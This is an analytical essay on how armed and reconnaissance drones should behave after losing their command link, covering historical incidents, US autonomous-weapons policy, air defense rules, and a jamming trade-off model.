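In late 2011, American operators lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth reconnaissance drone, over western Afghanistan. Iran then announced that it had the aircraft. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the command link to force the drone onto autopilot, then sent it false satellite navigation data. *More on the Captured U.S. Drone* (Schneier, 2011) quotes him as saying this made the drone land "on its own where we wanted it to", without anyone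 having to crack the control signals.

Whether this story is plausible depends on what the drone does by default when it loses its link. Spoofing can mislead a drone that flies home and lands by itself. But according to The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), the RQ-170 was supposed to orbit until the link returned or the fuel ran out, not land by itself. The Aviationist also found it hard to believe that the aircraft had met no obstacle and suffered only minor damage on landing. If its account of the procedure is right, spoofing might have shifted the orbit into Iran, but the drone would have come down without power once its fuel ran out.

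In ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011), a senior American military official said there was no sign of jamming or a cyber attack, and that the military was treating the loss as a malfunction. He added that the drone might be largely intact, depending on its glide path. Its good condition is therefore weak evidence for the Iranian story, because a drone that malfunctioned and glided down gently could also have landed in good condition.

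Outside experts doubted the claim but did not rule it out. A WIRED article quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) called spoofing much harder than Iran's boast suggested, but not implausible. The analysts in TechCentral.ie's *Spy drone GPS spoofing claims doubted by security analysts* (2011) wanted more details before accepting the claim. Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version, since Iran gained prestige from an electronic capture and the United States had an interest in not admitting a weakness. Under either version, the drone's default behavior left a secret aircraft for Iran to recover.

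### Landing at once or destroying the aircraft

A ground robot can stop where it is, but an aircraft needs somewhere to land. Landing immediately gets it out of the way of other aircraft. A large drone needs a runway, while a small drone with rotors may need only a few square meters of clear ground, though even that may not be available over a town or forest. DeltaQuad's tactical drone and drones that run PX4 can also take the more drastic step of stopping their motors or terminating the flight. Over enemy ground, any of these actions can let the enemy capture the drone.

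Self-destruction is meant to prevent capture. A drone that has lost contact can erase its data, set off a charge or dive into the ground, but it has to start the process itself. Operators can remotely wipe the data on the Predator and the Reaper, a larger armed drone. Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) pointed out that this command might not work once the link is dead, which is when capture becomes likely.

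An automatic trigger solves that problem, but a false alarm would destroy the drone. If a link has a 30% chance of losing each heartbeat, independently of the others, a drone that self-destructs after five misses in a row would last about ten minutes on average. Self-destruction therefore needs a much longer timeout or further evidence, such as nearly empty tanks over enemy territory.

The mechanism can also be triggered by mistake. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relayed a Pentagon test report in which a Fire Scout operator's headset wire pressed the spacebar and started the helicopter's self-destruct sequence, though the blog thought the headlines about the case were sensational. Destroying the aircraft also drops debris, and perhaps an exploding warhead, on anyone below. Treaties require some weapons to self-destruct, but to protect civilians rather than to keep secrets.

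When a drone neither returns nor destroys itself, its owners may have to shoot it down. On September 13, 2009, American controllers lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reported that the drone was heading for the border with Tajikistan. An F-15E pilot brought it down with a Sidewinder missile, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*. An Air Force spokesman said the order to shoot came only after every attempt to regain control had failed.

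The Reaper struck a mountainside in a remote area. There were no reports of civilian injuries or damage, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Using a crewed jet let commanders choose where the drone would fall, which an automatic self-destruct charge might not have done, but it required a fighter within reach.

In October 2024, a Russian jet, apparently an Su-57, shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth combat drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reported that analysts thought the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. The jet's pilot may have been trying to restore contact before someone decided to destroy the drone to keep Ukraine from capturing it.

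Neither government had commented officially. According to Janes, Russian news channels quoted unnamed defense officials as saying that the drone had malfunctioned during a test flight and that the accompanying aircraft had fired for safety reasons. If the shot was meant to prevent capture, it only partly worked. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) reported that Ukrainian forces had recovered large and relatively intact pieces.

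### Carrying on along the route

DeltaQuad's tactical drone normally returns when it loses its link, but if it is carrying out a mission plan, it continues by default. According to the manual, crews expect to lose communication on missions with the "stealth switch" on. A drone that turned back whenever it lost its link could not fly those missions. The X10 allows an automated task to continue only until its timer runs out.

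Flying on requires a complete route and a reliable position for the whole flight, because nobody can correct a mistake on the way. In 2026, long-range Ukrainian drones repeatedly went off course because their position was wrong. On March 25, one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometers from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was hurt. Estonia's military commander said it was almost certainly carrying explosives, whether it was an attack drone or a decoy. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reported that another had detonated in Latvia earlier the same night, and that a third had crashed in Lithuania that week.

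Officials and analysts thought Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation were the likely cause. Distance also makes any error worse. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometers from Ukrainian territory. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading error of one degree puts a drone 17 kilometers off course, and an error of three degrees is enough to cover the gap between Ust-Luga and Auvere.

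Whether Russia deliberately steers the drones into NATO countries is disputed. After a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on May 19, a Ukrainian spokesman blamed Russia for redirecting it, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Military Times found it unclear whether Russia was redirecting drones or merely defending its ports with interference that sent them astray. Moscow accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. Where the drones come down does not settle the question, because their routes skirt the borders of these countries, as KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports* explained, and a drone that had merely lost its way could easily cross.

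Russian drones have strayed too. Military Times reported that one carrying about two kilograms of explosives was found about 100 kilometers inside Lithuania in the summer of 2025.

By June 2026, stray drones had caused no deaths or significant damage in Latvia (AviationPros, *NATO Jets Shoot Down Drone in Latvian Airspace*, 2026). But Latvia's prime minister had announced her resignation in May after a drone crashed near an oil storage site (The Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026). The incursions continued in November, when at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in one night and authorities warned the 300,000 residents of Kaunas, Lithuania (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). When another drone crossed into Latvia on November 27, the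 military could not say where it came from (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

These accounts give bad navigation as the cause, rather than a lost command link, but a drone without a link can have the same problem, with no operator to correct it. A forbidden zone written into the software would not stop a spoofed drone, because the software would rely on the false position. A limit on flight time could still end the flight if the drone kept its own clock, but it could not ensure that the drone fell somewhere safe.

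The table compares the defaults on four risks, leaving aside whether the weapon is locked.

| Default | Capture | Collision | Revealing the base | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly home | Low if it arrives; high if a false position leads it to the enemy | Along the route and near the landing place | High if it flies straight to its operators | Low with a clear landing place; higher if the fuel runs out on the way |
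| Wait | High if the fuel runs out over enemy ground | Grows with time in shared airspace | Low, unless it circles near the base | Depends on what is below when the fuel runs out |
| Wait, then fly home | As for flying home, but with less fuel in reserve | Present during both the wait and the trip | As for flying home, but delayed | Higher if the wait uses up the reserve |
| Land at once | High over enemy ground | Brief, during the descent | Low, unless it is near the base | High over a town or a road |
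| Self-destruct | Lower, though wreckage may survive | Brief, from falling debris | Low, unless it is near the base | High over people, especially with a live warhead |
| Fly on | High if it strays and comes down intact | Along the whole route | Low on the way out | High if its position is false or people have moved into its path |

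## Hold fire or continue: what the weapon is allowed to do

A drone that keeps flying after losing its link is still armed. The people who set its default behavior can forbid all attacks, let it attack anything its software identifies as fitting its orders, or choose something in between.

### Four rules for force without contact

The strictest rule is no engagement, which keeps the weapon locked until contact and permission return.

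A looser rule lets the machine attack only a target that a person has already chosen. This suits a bridge, which will be in the same place twelve minutes later, but a truck may have moved. If it drives under some trees and two similar trucks come out on the other side, the software has to work out which one the operator meant, which is close to choosing a target itself. Ukrainian pilots using drones that lock on for the final approach pick the target just before impact, so it has much less time to move.

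Commanders can also approve a class of targets, such as any air defense radar inside a set area before 15:00. A person sets the type, place and time, and the software identifies the objects that fit. Wider limits give the software more chances to misidentify something. Suppose a drone is searching for military trucks, its camera passes over 200 civilian vehicles an hour, and its software mistakes one in 1,000 for a target. If no real target turns up first, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 10% in half an hour, 18% in an hour and 33% in two hours. Searching an area with half as many civilian vehicles lowers the risk as much as halving the time.

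The loosest rule gives the machine a goal and some prohibitions, and leaves the rest to its software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for drones that can take a goal, plan a route, find a target and choose how to strike it. Bondar and Mande, who wrote it, thought nobody had fielded a complete version, though Russia had come closest with a drone called the V2U.

| Rule after the link is lost | What the machine may attack | What a person has decided | Class under US policy |
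|---|---|---|---|
| No engagement | Nothing | That any attack requires contact | Depends on how it works while connected |
| Chosen target only | One target or one particular group | Which target | Semi-autonomous |
| Class within limits | Anything that fits the description | The type, place and time | Autonomous |
| Free within the last orders | Whatever the software judges to serve the aim | The aim and the prohibitions | Autonomous |

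The last column follows from the definitions in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive. An operator who selects a particular formation of enemy tanks has chosen a specific target group, so a weapon limited to that formation is semi-autonomous. A weapon that may attack any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a class of target and the weapon has to select its own targets within it.

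### The 2012 rule on lost communications

If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, the Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed it to finish an attack on a target already chosen, but prohibited it from selecting and engaging targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

The rule did not cover semi-autonomous weapons on crewed aircraft or ships. It also did not cover autonomous weapons, which select their own targets with or without a link.

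The clause was also a condition for avoiding a special review, rather than a ban. It appeared in a list of weapons that could go through ordinary procurement. A drone that picked new targets after losing contact needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. An article in War on the Rocks treated the belief that the directive prohibits fully autonomous weapons as a myth, because the directive prohibits no type of them.

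The 2023 version dropped the clause but kept most of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it still needs senior approval.

The explicit instruction to design for a lost link has disappeared. Designers still have a general duty to minimize failures, and the glossary lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. But the test for review now depends on what the designers intend. If a drone follows the wrong truck out of the trees and attacks it, it has attacked a target that no operator selected, although nobody intended it to work that way.

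### Stopping or asking an operator

Under the directive, both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must either end an engagement outside their limits or "obtain additional operator input."

The 2012 version of the rule named only one limit, a timeframe. The 2023 version added a geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. It also replaced "seek" with "obtain". A drone that has lost its link can still seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but it cannot obtain any, so under the 2023 wording it has to stop. The drafters may not have had this case in mind, but the change makes it harder to argue that the drone may continue the engagement.

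The rule does not set a maximum time or area. If a commander approved attacks anywhere in a province for as long as the fuel lasted, the weapon would rarely reach those limits.

The directive exempts some operator-supervised autonomous weapons used for defense from senior review, including those that protect bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. All of these weapons may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

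By definition, the operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end its engagements even when the system fails, including when jamming causes the failure. A sailor on a crewed ship can reach a switch, but an order to an uncrewed boat far from its operators has to travel by radio. If the link is dead, the boat's gun can come closest to meeting the definition by ceasing fire on its own, though the directive does not state this explicitly.

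Engineers might also change a weapon's default after it has passed review. The directive requires a new review of a modified autonomous weapon if its algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that applied to the approved version. Switching the default from "hold fire" to "continue" would probably require a new review, though the directive does not define "substantially".

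The policy also has gaps. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example through a wire. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review, and Human Rights Watch urged the department to limit these waivers. The waiver does not cover the general duty to end an engagement or obtain operator input.

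### American policy in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year afterward, according to CSIS. On August 13, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), still gave January 2023 as the most recent update. No published replacement has been found since, so the 2023 text quoted above is the latest known version.

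One of the memorandum's four pillars requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). CSIS describes controllability as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. Operators can do neither once they lose contact, so an updated directive would need to define controllability for a machine they cannot reach.

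Bondar and Mande want the update to go further and treat targeting software as a weapon system, even if it runs far from any drone. Their proposal would affect the rule that a drone may attack only a target chosen before the link failed. If software at headquarters chose the target and sent it to the drone without a person's decision, the drone would be carrying out a machine's choice when it completed the attack.

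The US military had already revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine, which is unpublished, sets out how the military decides what to fire at. The passage about AI initiating actions while humans monitor them is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the chapter also warns that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

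The doctrine is more cautious elsewhere. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area whatever tools they use.

In reply, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the revisions to a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. Neither the reply nor the passages Bloomberg quoted address what a weapon should do when its commander cannot reach it.

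The department is preparing to use many more of these machines. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The target for the command to begin initial operations is October 1, 2027, according to a one-page memo of November 30 that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo's mission statement emphasizes building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply.

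### Air defense crews out of contact

Long before armed drones, armies had to decide what a weapon may do when it loses contact, because missile crews can lose contact too. In American air defense doctrine, "autonomous operation" traditionally means how a unit operates after losing all communications with higher command. Its commander then takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets.

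This does not let the crew fire at whatever it likes. An air defense battery, a unit with its own launchers and usually its own radar, works under rules of engagement and a weapons control status. The status sets how sure the crew must be before it fires:

- **Weapons free:** the crew may fire at any aircraft that it has not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** the crew may fire only at aircraft that it has positively identified as hostile.
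- **Weapons hold:** the crew may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

A battery that loses contact generally keeps the last status it received, unless its standing orders specify a different one for lost contact. Under weapons hold, it can then fire only in self-defense, because it can no longer receive a formal order to fire. Under weapons tight, it can keep firing but has to identify aircraft without help from headquarters. Weapons free is the most dangerous status for friendly aircraft, because the crew may not be told that one is approaching.

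Commanders could give a drone similar limits before takeoff. If the drone lost contact, its software would apply those limits, and its authority to fire would not expand. But a missile crew can wait if something on the screen looks odd, while a drone's software can pause only for reasons its designers built in. The self-defense exception is also harder to justify for a drone because it has no crew on board to protect.

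An exception for self-defense can go badly wrong even with people in charge. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The Patriot crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile and fired in self-defense. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so it had to contact its battalion through a neighboring unit's radio. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly if they'd had a fuller picture of the airspace.

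### Harpy and weapons that need no link

Some weapons need no link after launch. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition that attacks radars. It flies to an area its crew programmed before launch, circles while searching for radar signals, and dives on a source whose signal matches one on its stored list. Jamming a command link therefore has no effect on it.

Switching off a radar is less useful as a defense against a Harpy than against an ordinary radar-seeking missile. A radar crew that sees a missile coming can stop transmitting for the few minutes of its flight, but a Harpy can stay overhead for hours, and the radar is useless to its owners while it is off.

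The Harpy follows the rule that allows attacks on a class of targets within a set area and time. A radar signal is a fairly good sign of a military target, and is much easier to recognize than a truck in traffic. But it doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna, or whether the two sides agreed to a ceasefire an hour ago.

If the United States fielded a weapon like this, it would count as autonomous under the 2023 definitions and need the senior review, because a type of radar is a class of targets, not a specific group. The old clause on lost communications would not have applied to it, but the duty to end an engagement outside its limits would apply.

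Israel Aerospace Industries later built the Harop, which adds a camera and a data link so that an operator can select a target or call off an attack. With the Harop, unlike the Harpy, someone has to decide whether it should still attack after losing its link, and what it may attack if it does.

### Commander's intent for a machine

Officers are supposed to tell their subordinates what an operation is for as well as what to do. This statement of purpose, known as commander's intent, lets a lieutenant who has lost contact abandon a failed plan and still do something useful. Some governments have given commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in case headquarters can no longer give orders.

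Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, cites a 2025 article from the institute that argued for giving uncrewed systems a version of commander's intent so that they can continue useful missions after losing contact. More recent analysis from the institute listed what this would include, such as boundaries, limits on target recognition, rules for aborting, and conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or engaging.

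The case for letting a weapon continue after it loses contact is mainly practical. CSIS says most of today's drones depend so heavily on their operators that they crash or drift off course when someone cuts the link. An article in War on the Rocks says the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It also argues that people exercise judgment when they authorize force before deploying a weapon. On this view, the commander who approves the conditions remains accountable for what the weapon does while out of contact.

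But a list of conditions is a poor substitute for understanding an order's purpose. A lieutenant ordered to blow up a bridge so that enemy tanks cannot cross would stop if he found his own side's infantry on it, even if nobody had mentioned that possibility. A drone given the bridge's coordinates, a deadline and an instruction to abort if it detects civilians would stop only if somebody had also thought of friendly troops and its sensors could recognize them.

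More capable AI might work from a written purpose and handle cases that nobody foresaw. The commander would then find it harder to predict what the machine might attack, which weakens the claim that he exercised judgment over the attack by approving the machine's deployment. Encoded intent is therefore easiest to defend when it is narrow, as with a fixed target or a distinctive radar in an area with few civilians.

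### When the last order is out of date

The main legal objection to attacking without contact is that a strike that was lawful when the commander approved it can be unlawful by the time it happens. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires those who authorize or operate these weapons to follow the law of war.

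The duty depends on someone noticing the change and being able to act on it. If a bus pulls up beside the target, a commander without a link cannot call off the strike. The drone could, but its software may not recognize the bus or may have no rule for it.

The longer a weapon operates without contact, the less its commander's original approval can justify the attack. Defenders of these weapons can reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or so. Suppose that in each hour after approval, commanders would cancel 5% of the strikes still pending. The chance that a commander would want to cancel is then less than 0.1% during a shell's one-minute flight, 1% during the twelve-minute drone flight, and 26% over a six-hour search.

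Oktenli proposes legal review of the rules in advance and letting a weapon keep only the permissions whose supporting evidence still holds. The weapon could still attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need fresh confirmation from outside for others. A radar at a known military site might belong to the first group and a vehicle on a public road to the second.

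This covers only changes that the weapon's sensors can detect, not a surrender negotiated elsewhere or a commander's change of mind. Oktenli also cites an essay in the Army journal *Military Review* recommending that commanders withdraw a weapon's delegated authority when conditions change, but such revocation needs a working link.

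## Why jamming makes every default costly

An enemy with a jammer can decide when a drone falls back on its default. If the enemy also knows what the default is, it can use jamming to make the drone hold fire, turn around or wait. The owner therefore has to consider the enemy's response when choosing a default.

### What a jammer gains from each default

If drones hold fire when they lose contact, the enemy can protect everything within a jammer's range without having to find the drones or shoot them down. A jammer with a range of 5 kilometers covers about 79 square kilometers. According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, jamming routinely severs operators' links in Ukraine's "kill zone", which the commander of the country's drone forces describes as roughly 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front.

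If drones return to base instead, the enemy can drive them away with much less jamming. Some autopilots keep flying home after contact resumes unless the pilot overrides them, so the jamming has to last only until the timeout expires and the drone turns around. If the drone was 20 minutes from base, a few seconds of jamming can keep it away for at least 40 minutes while it flies home, gets a fresh battery and comes back.

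A returning drone may also lead the enemy to its operators. Funker530's *Russian Drone Gets Tracked Home by Ukrainian SOF* presents footage from a Ukrainian special operations team that followed a Russian drone to its launch building, then destroyed the building with explosive drones. This is one case from a combat-video site, and the account does not mention jamming. But an enemy who could trigger the return by jamming would not have to wait for the drone to finish its mission. The return flight may only confirm what the enemy already knows, since commercial drones are very easy to track and often expose their operators' location, according to a trainer of Ukrainian drone pilots in a Michigan Public report (2022).

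Some drones can avoid turning back at the edge of a jammed area. A drone from the company KrattWorks compares its camera view with stored satellite images to find its position. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reported that the drone can either return home or fly through the jamming until satellite navigation comes back. At 30 meters a second, a drone would cross a zone 10 kilometers wide in under six minutes. It could keep its weapon locked while crossing, but then it could not attack a target if the enemy had parked the jammer next to it.

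An enemy can end the mission of a drone that loiters when it loses contact by jamming it until it runs low on power. If the drone can spare ten minutes of battery before it must leave, ten minutes of jamming is enough. Circling in one place also gives gunners more time to shoot at it.

Jamming saves the target under every default except continuing the attack. Even then, it stops the operator from calling off the attack and cuts off the video that might show a reason to do so. The enemy could then put a decoy in the drone's path, knowing that no operator could stop the drone from attacking it. An enemy who wanted evidence of an atrocity could even jam the link when civilians were close to the target.

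Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a more extreme case. In a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their own link, leaving the enemy nothing to jam, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human input. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

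### A small model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers can show how the enemy's response affects the choice between holding fire and continuing. Let *V* be the value of a mission to the drone's owner and *j* the share of missions the enemy jams. Let *w* be the chance that a weapon attacks wrongly after losing its link, and *H* the harm if it does. A wrong attack might hit a bus, friendly troops or a target the commander no longer wants to strike.

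A drone that holds fire loses the value of every jammed mission. A drone that continues completes its jammed missions but sometimes attacks wrongly. The average losses per mission are:

Holding: *jV*

Continuing: *jwH*

Suppose *V* is 10, *w* is 0.05 and *H* is 400. One wrong attack is then as bad as 40 lost missions, and a weapon without a link attacks wrongly in one of every 20 attempts. Letting a jammed drone continue causes an average harm of 0.05 × 400, or 20, to save a mission worth 10. If the enemy jams half of all missions whatever the default, holding loses an average of 5 per mission and continuing loses 10, so holding is better.

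But the enemy may not jam both kinds of drone equally. A jammer's transmissions reveal its position and can disrupt its own side's radios, and it can cover only one place at a time. The enemy has more reason to accept these drawbacks if jamming will stop an attack than if the drone will attack anyway. Suppose drones that hold are jammed on 80% of missions and drones that continue on only 20%, perhaps by jammers aimed at something else. The expected loss per mission is now 0.8 × 10, or 8, for holding and 0.2 × 0.05 × 400, or 4, for continuing. Continuing has become the better choice because of how the enemy responds, although the weapon is no safer than before.

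Continuing loses less than holding if holding draws more than *wH*/*V* times as much jamming as continuing does. With these numbers *wH*/*V* is 2, so continuing loses less if holding draws more than twice as much jamming.

Game theorists call this kind of problem a Stackelberg game. A leader moves first, knowing that a follower will see the move and choose the best reply. *Active RIS-Aided Anti-Jamming Wireless Communications* (2025) models radio jamming as such a game, with the legitimate transmitter as leader and the jammer as follower. In its model, the jammer has exactly one best combination of power and beam direction for each strategy the transmitter could choose. A drone's owner also moves first, by choosing a default to which a jammer can then respond, although the paper studies radio signals rather than weapons.

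A real enemy might not respond this strongly. The 80% and 20% figures are invented, and no published study appears to have measured how jamming changes with a drone's default. In a large war, jammers may run almost constantly against dozens of drone types, so one type's default would make little difference. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts that the United States and China would concentrate on disrupting each other's communications in any armed conflict. That is closer to equal jamming, under which holding was the better choice. A selective response is easier to imagine in a small confrontation, where the enemy can watch one drone and decide whether to jam it.

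Depending on a link can make drone strikes much less likely to succeed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. Jamming accounts for only part of this difference, because the software also makes up for unskilled operators. A drone can also navigate by itself without being allowed to attack by itself. Still, figures like these help explain why a 2024 opinion article in Breaking Defense cited better electronic warfare as a reason for American policymakers to reconsider their hesitancy about weapons that make lethal decisions without a human.

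### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the average loss per mission under different assumptions. *V*, *w* and *H* are 10, 0.05 and 400 unless a row gives another value.

| Assumption | Holding loses | Continuing loses | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy jams 50% of missions under either default | 5 | 10 | Holding |
| The enemy jams 80% under holding, 20% under continuing | 8 | 4 | Continuing |
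| 80% and 20%, with *w* raised to 0.12 | 8 | 9.6 | Holding |
| 80% and 20%, with a 2% chance of a wrong attack when the link works | 9.6 | 10.4 | Holding |
| 50% under either default, but the owner counts only a quarter of the harm | 5 | 2.5 | Continuing |
| 80% and 20%, with a better link that defeats three-quarters of the jamming | 2 | 1 | Continuing |

Jamming can raise *w* because an enemy who attacks the command link may also attack satellite navigation. 19FortyFive described Pokrova, a Ukrainian system that feeds false positions to Russian attack drones so that they crash away from their targets, and suggested it might also be sending some back toward Russian lines. With jamming at 80% and 20%, continuing loses its advantage once *w* passes 0.10, twice the original value. An owner who estimates *w* on a test range with working navigation could easily be wrong by that much.

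The basic model also ignores wrong attacks by drones that still have a link. An operator can misidentify a truck too, and more missions reach the point of attack when the enemy jams less. In the table's fourth row, 80% of missions keep their link under continuing and 20% under holding, so this risk adds 6.4 to the loss from continuing and 1.6 to the loss from holding. Under these assumptions, a wrong-attack rate of 1.7% with a working link is enough to cancel the advantage of continuing.

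The people who choose the default may not be the ones who suffer when it goes wrong. If a drone kills civilians on the enemy's side, its owner may treat their deaths as a smaller loss than they are. With equal jamming, an owner who counts less than half of *H* will prefer continuing even though holding causes less harm overall. Small Wars Journal pointed out that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny. That could lead an owner to discount the harm further. But *V* can also include civilian lives, for example if the target is a launcher about to fire at a city.

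### Making the link harder to jam

A better link reduces the losses from both defaults. In the last row of the table, continuing still does better, but by 1 point instead of 4, and an owner might accept that difference to keep the power to call off attacks. A drone that holds fire does better than one that continues with an ordinary link once a better link cuts jamming from 80% of its missions to below 40%. Spending on the radio can therefore partly replace looser permission to attack.

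Some drones are controlled through a fiber-optic cable that unwinds from a spool as they fly, so there is no radio signal to jam. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* reported that these drones are no longer niche in Ukraine and make up a growing share of the drones that deliver munitions. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* noted that they stop working if the cable is cut, and that radio-controlled drones can carry heavier payloads.

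A radio link is easier to protect from jamming if it carries less data. CODE, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developed software for drones that work together under interference. Under its specifications, developers could count on no more than 50 kilobits a second back to a human commander, according to C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018). A 50-kilobyte photograph takes eight seconds to send at that rate. Live video might need 5 megabits a second, a hundred times as much. If the transmitter's power and frequency band stay the same, sending data at a hundredth of the rate puts a hundred times as much energy into each bit, so a jammer needs roughly a hundred times the power to drown out the signal.

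An order to stop needs far less data than a photograph, so it may get through when video cannot. An owner could set the drone to hold fire whenever this low-data link fails, which should happen less often than losing the video. But the operator would have less information, and a single photograph might lead him to approve a target he would have rejected after watching it move.

### Keeping the default secret

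In the model, the owner does best when the drone holds fire after losing contact but the enemy believes it will continue. The enemy then jams only 20% of missions, and the drone attacks nothing without contact, so the average loss is 2.

The deception is unlikely to last. An enemy who jams a drone can see what it does next, or capture it and study the software. If half the drones continued after losing contact, there would be only a 3% chance that five in a row would hold fire. After watching five hold fire, the enemy would have good reason to jam the rest.

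An owner could instead vary the default from drone to drone and keep the individual settings secret. Suppose the enemy values stopping an attack at 10 and the effort of jamming a drone at 3. If a quarter of the drones hold fire when jammed, jamming one at random gains the enemy an average of 2.5, which is less than the effort of 3. Jamming then stays at 20% of missions, and the owner's average loss is 3.5, compared with 4 if every drone continued. The loss is half a point smaller, but the owner has to explain why chance decided which weapons could attack without supervision.

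Nathan Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argued that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon. This is a good reason to hide a drone's route or the timing of its attack. It is a weaker reason to hide whether the drone attacks after losing its link, because an enemy who doesn't know this could provoke an attack by accident.

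Some proposals favor disclosure. The CNAS report recommends ways for uncrewed systems to show that their operators have lost control of them, so that others can keep their distance and do not mistake a malfunction for a hostile act. But a jammer's crew that sees such a signal also learns that the jamming has worked. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the U.S.-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy, which could include their lost-link defaults.

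Neither side could easily check what the other disclosed. According to CNAS, an outsider cannot readily verify the rules of engagement programmed into an uncrewed system, or whether a person is controlling it. A government can observe how another country's drones move and what markings they carry, but a promise that they hold fire when they lose contact depends on software that the owner could change quickly.

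### The objection that restraint rewards jamming

In his Modern War Institute article, Burak Oktenli addresses the objection that if weapons lose permissions as conditions get worse, an enemy who knows this will jam continuously to create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving a weapon with full authority does not defeat these attacks but "simply converts uncertainty into permission."

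In terms of the model, Oktenli assumes that the enemy jams about equally whatever the default is. If that is true, he is right that holding is better, at least as long as a wrong attack does as much harm as in the example. But his reply does not rule out that an enemy who is already jamming could jam more, or move jammers to where they stop the most attacks.

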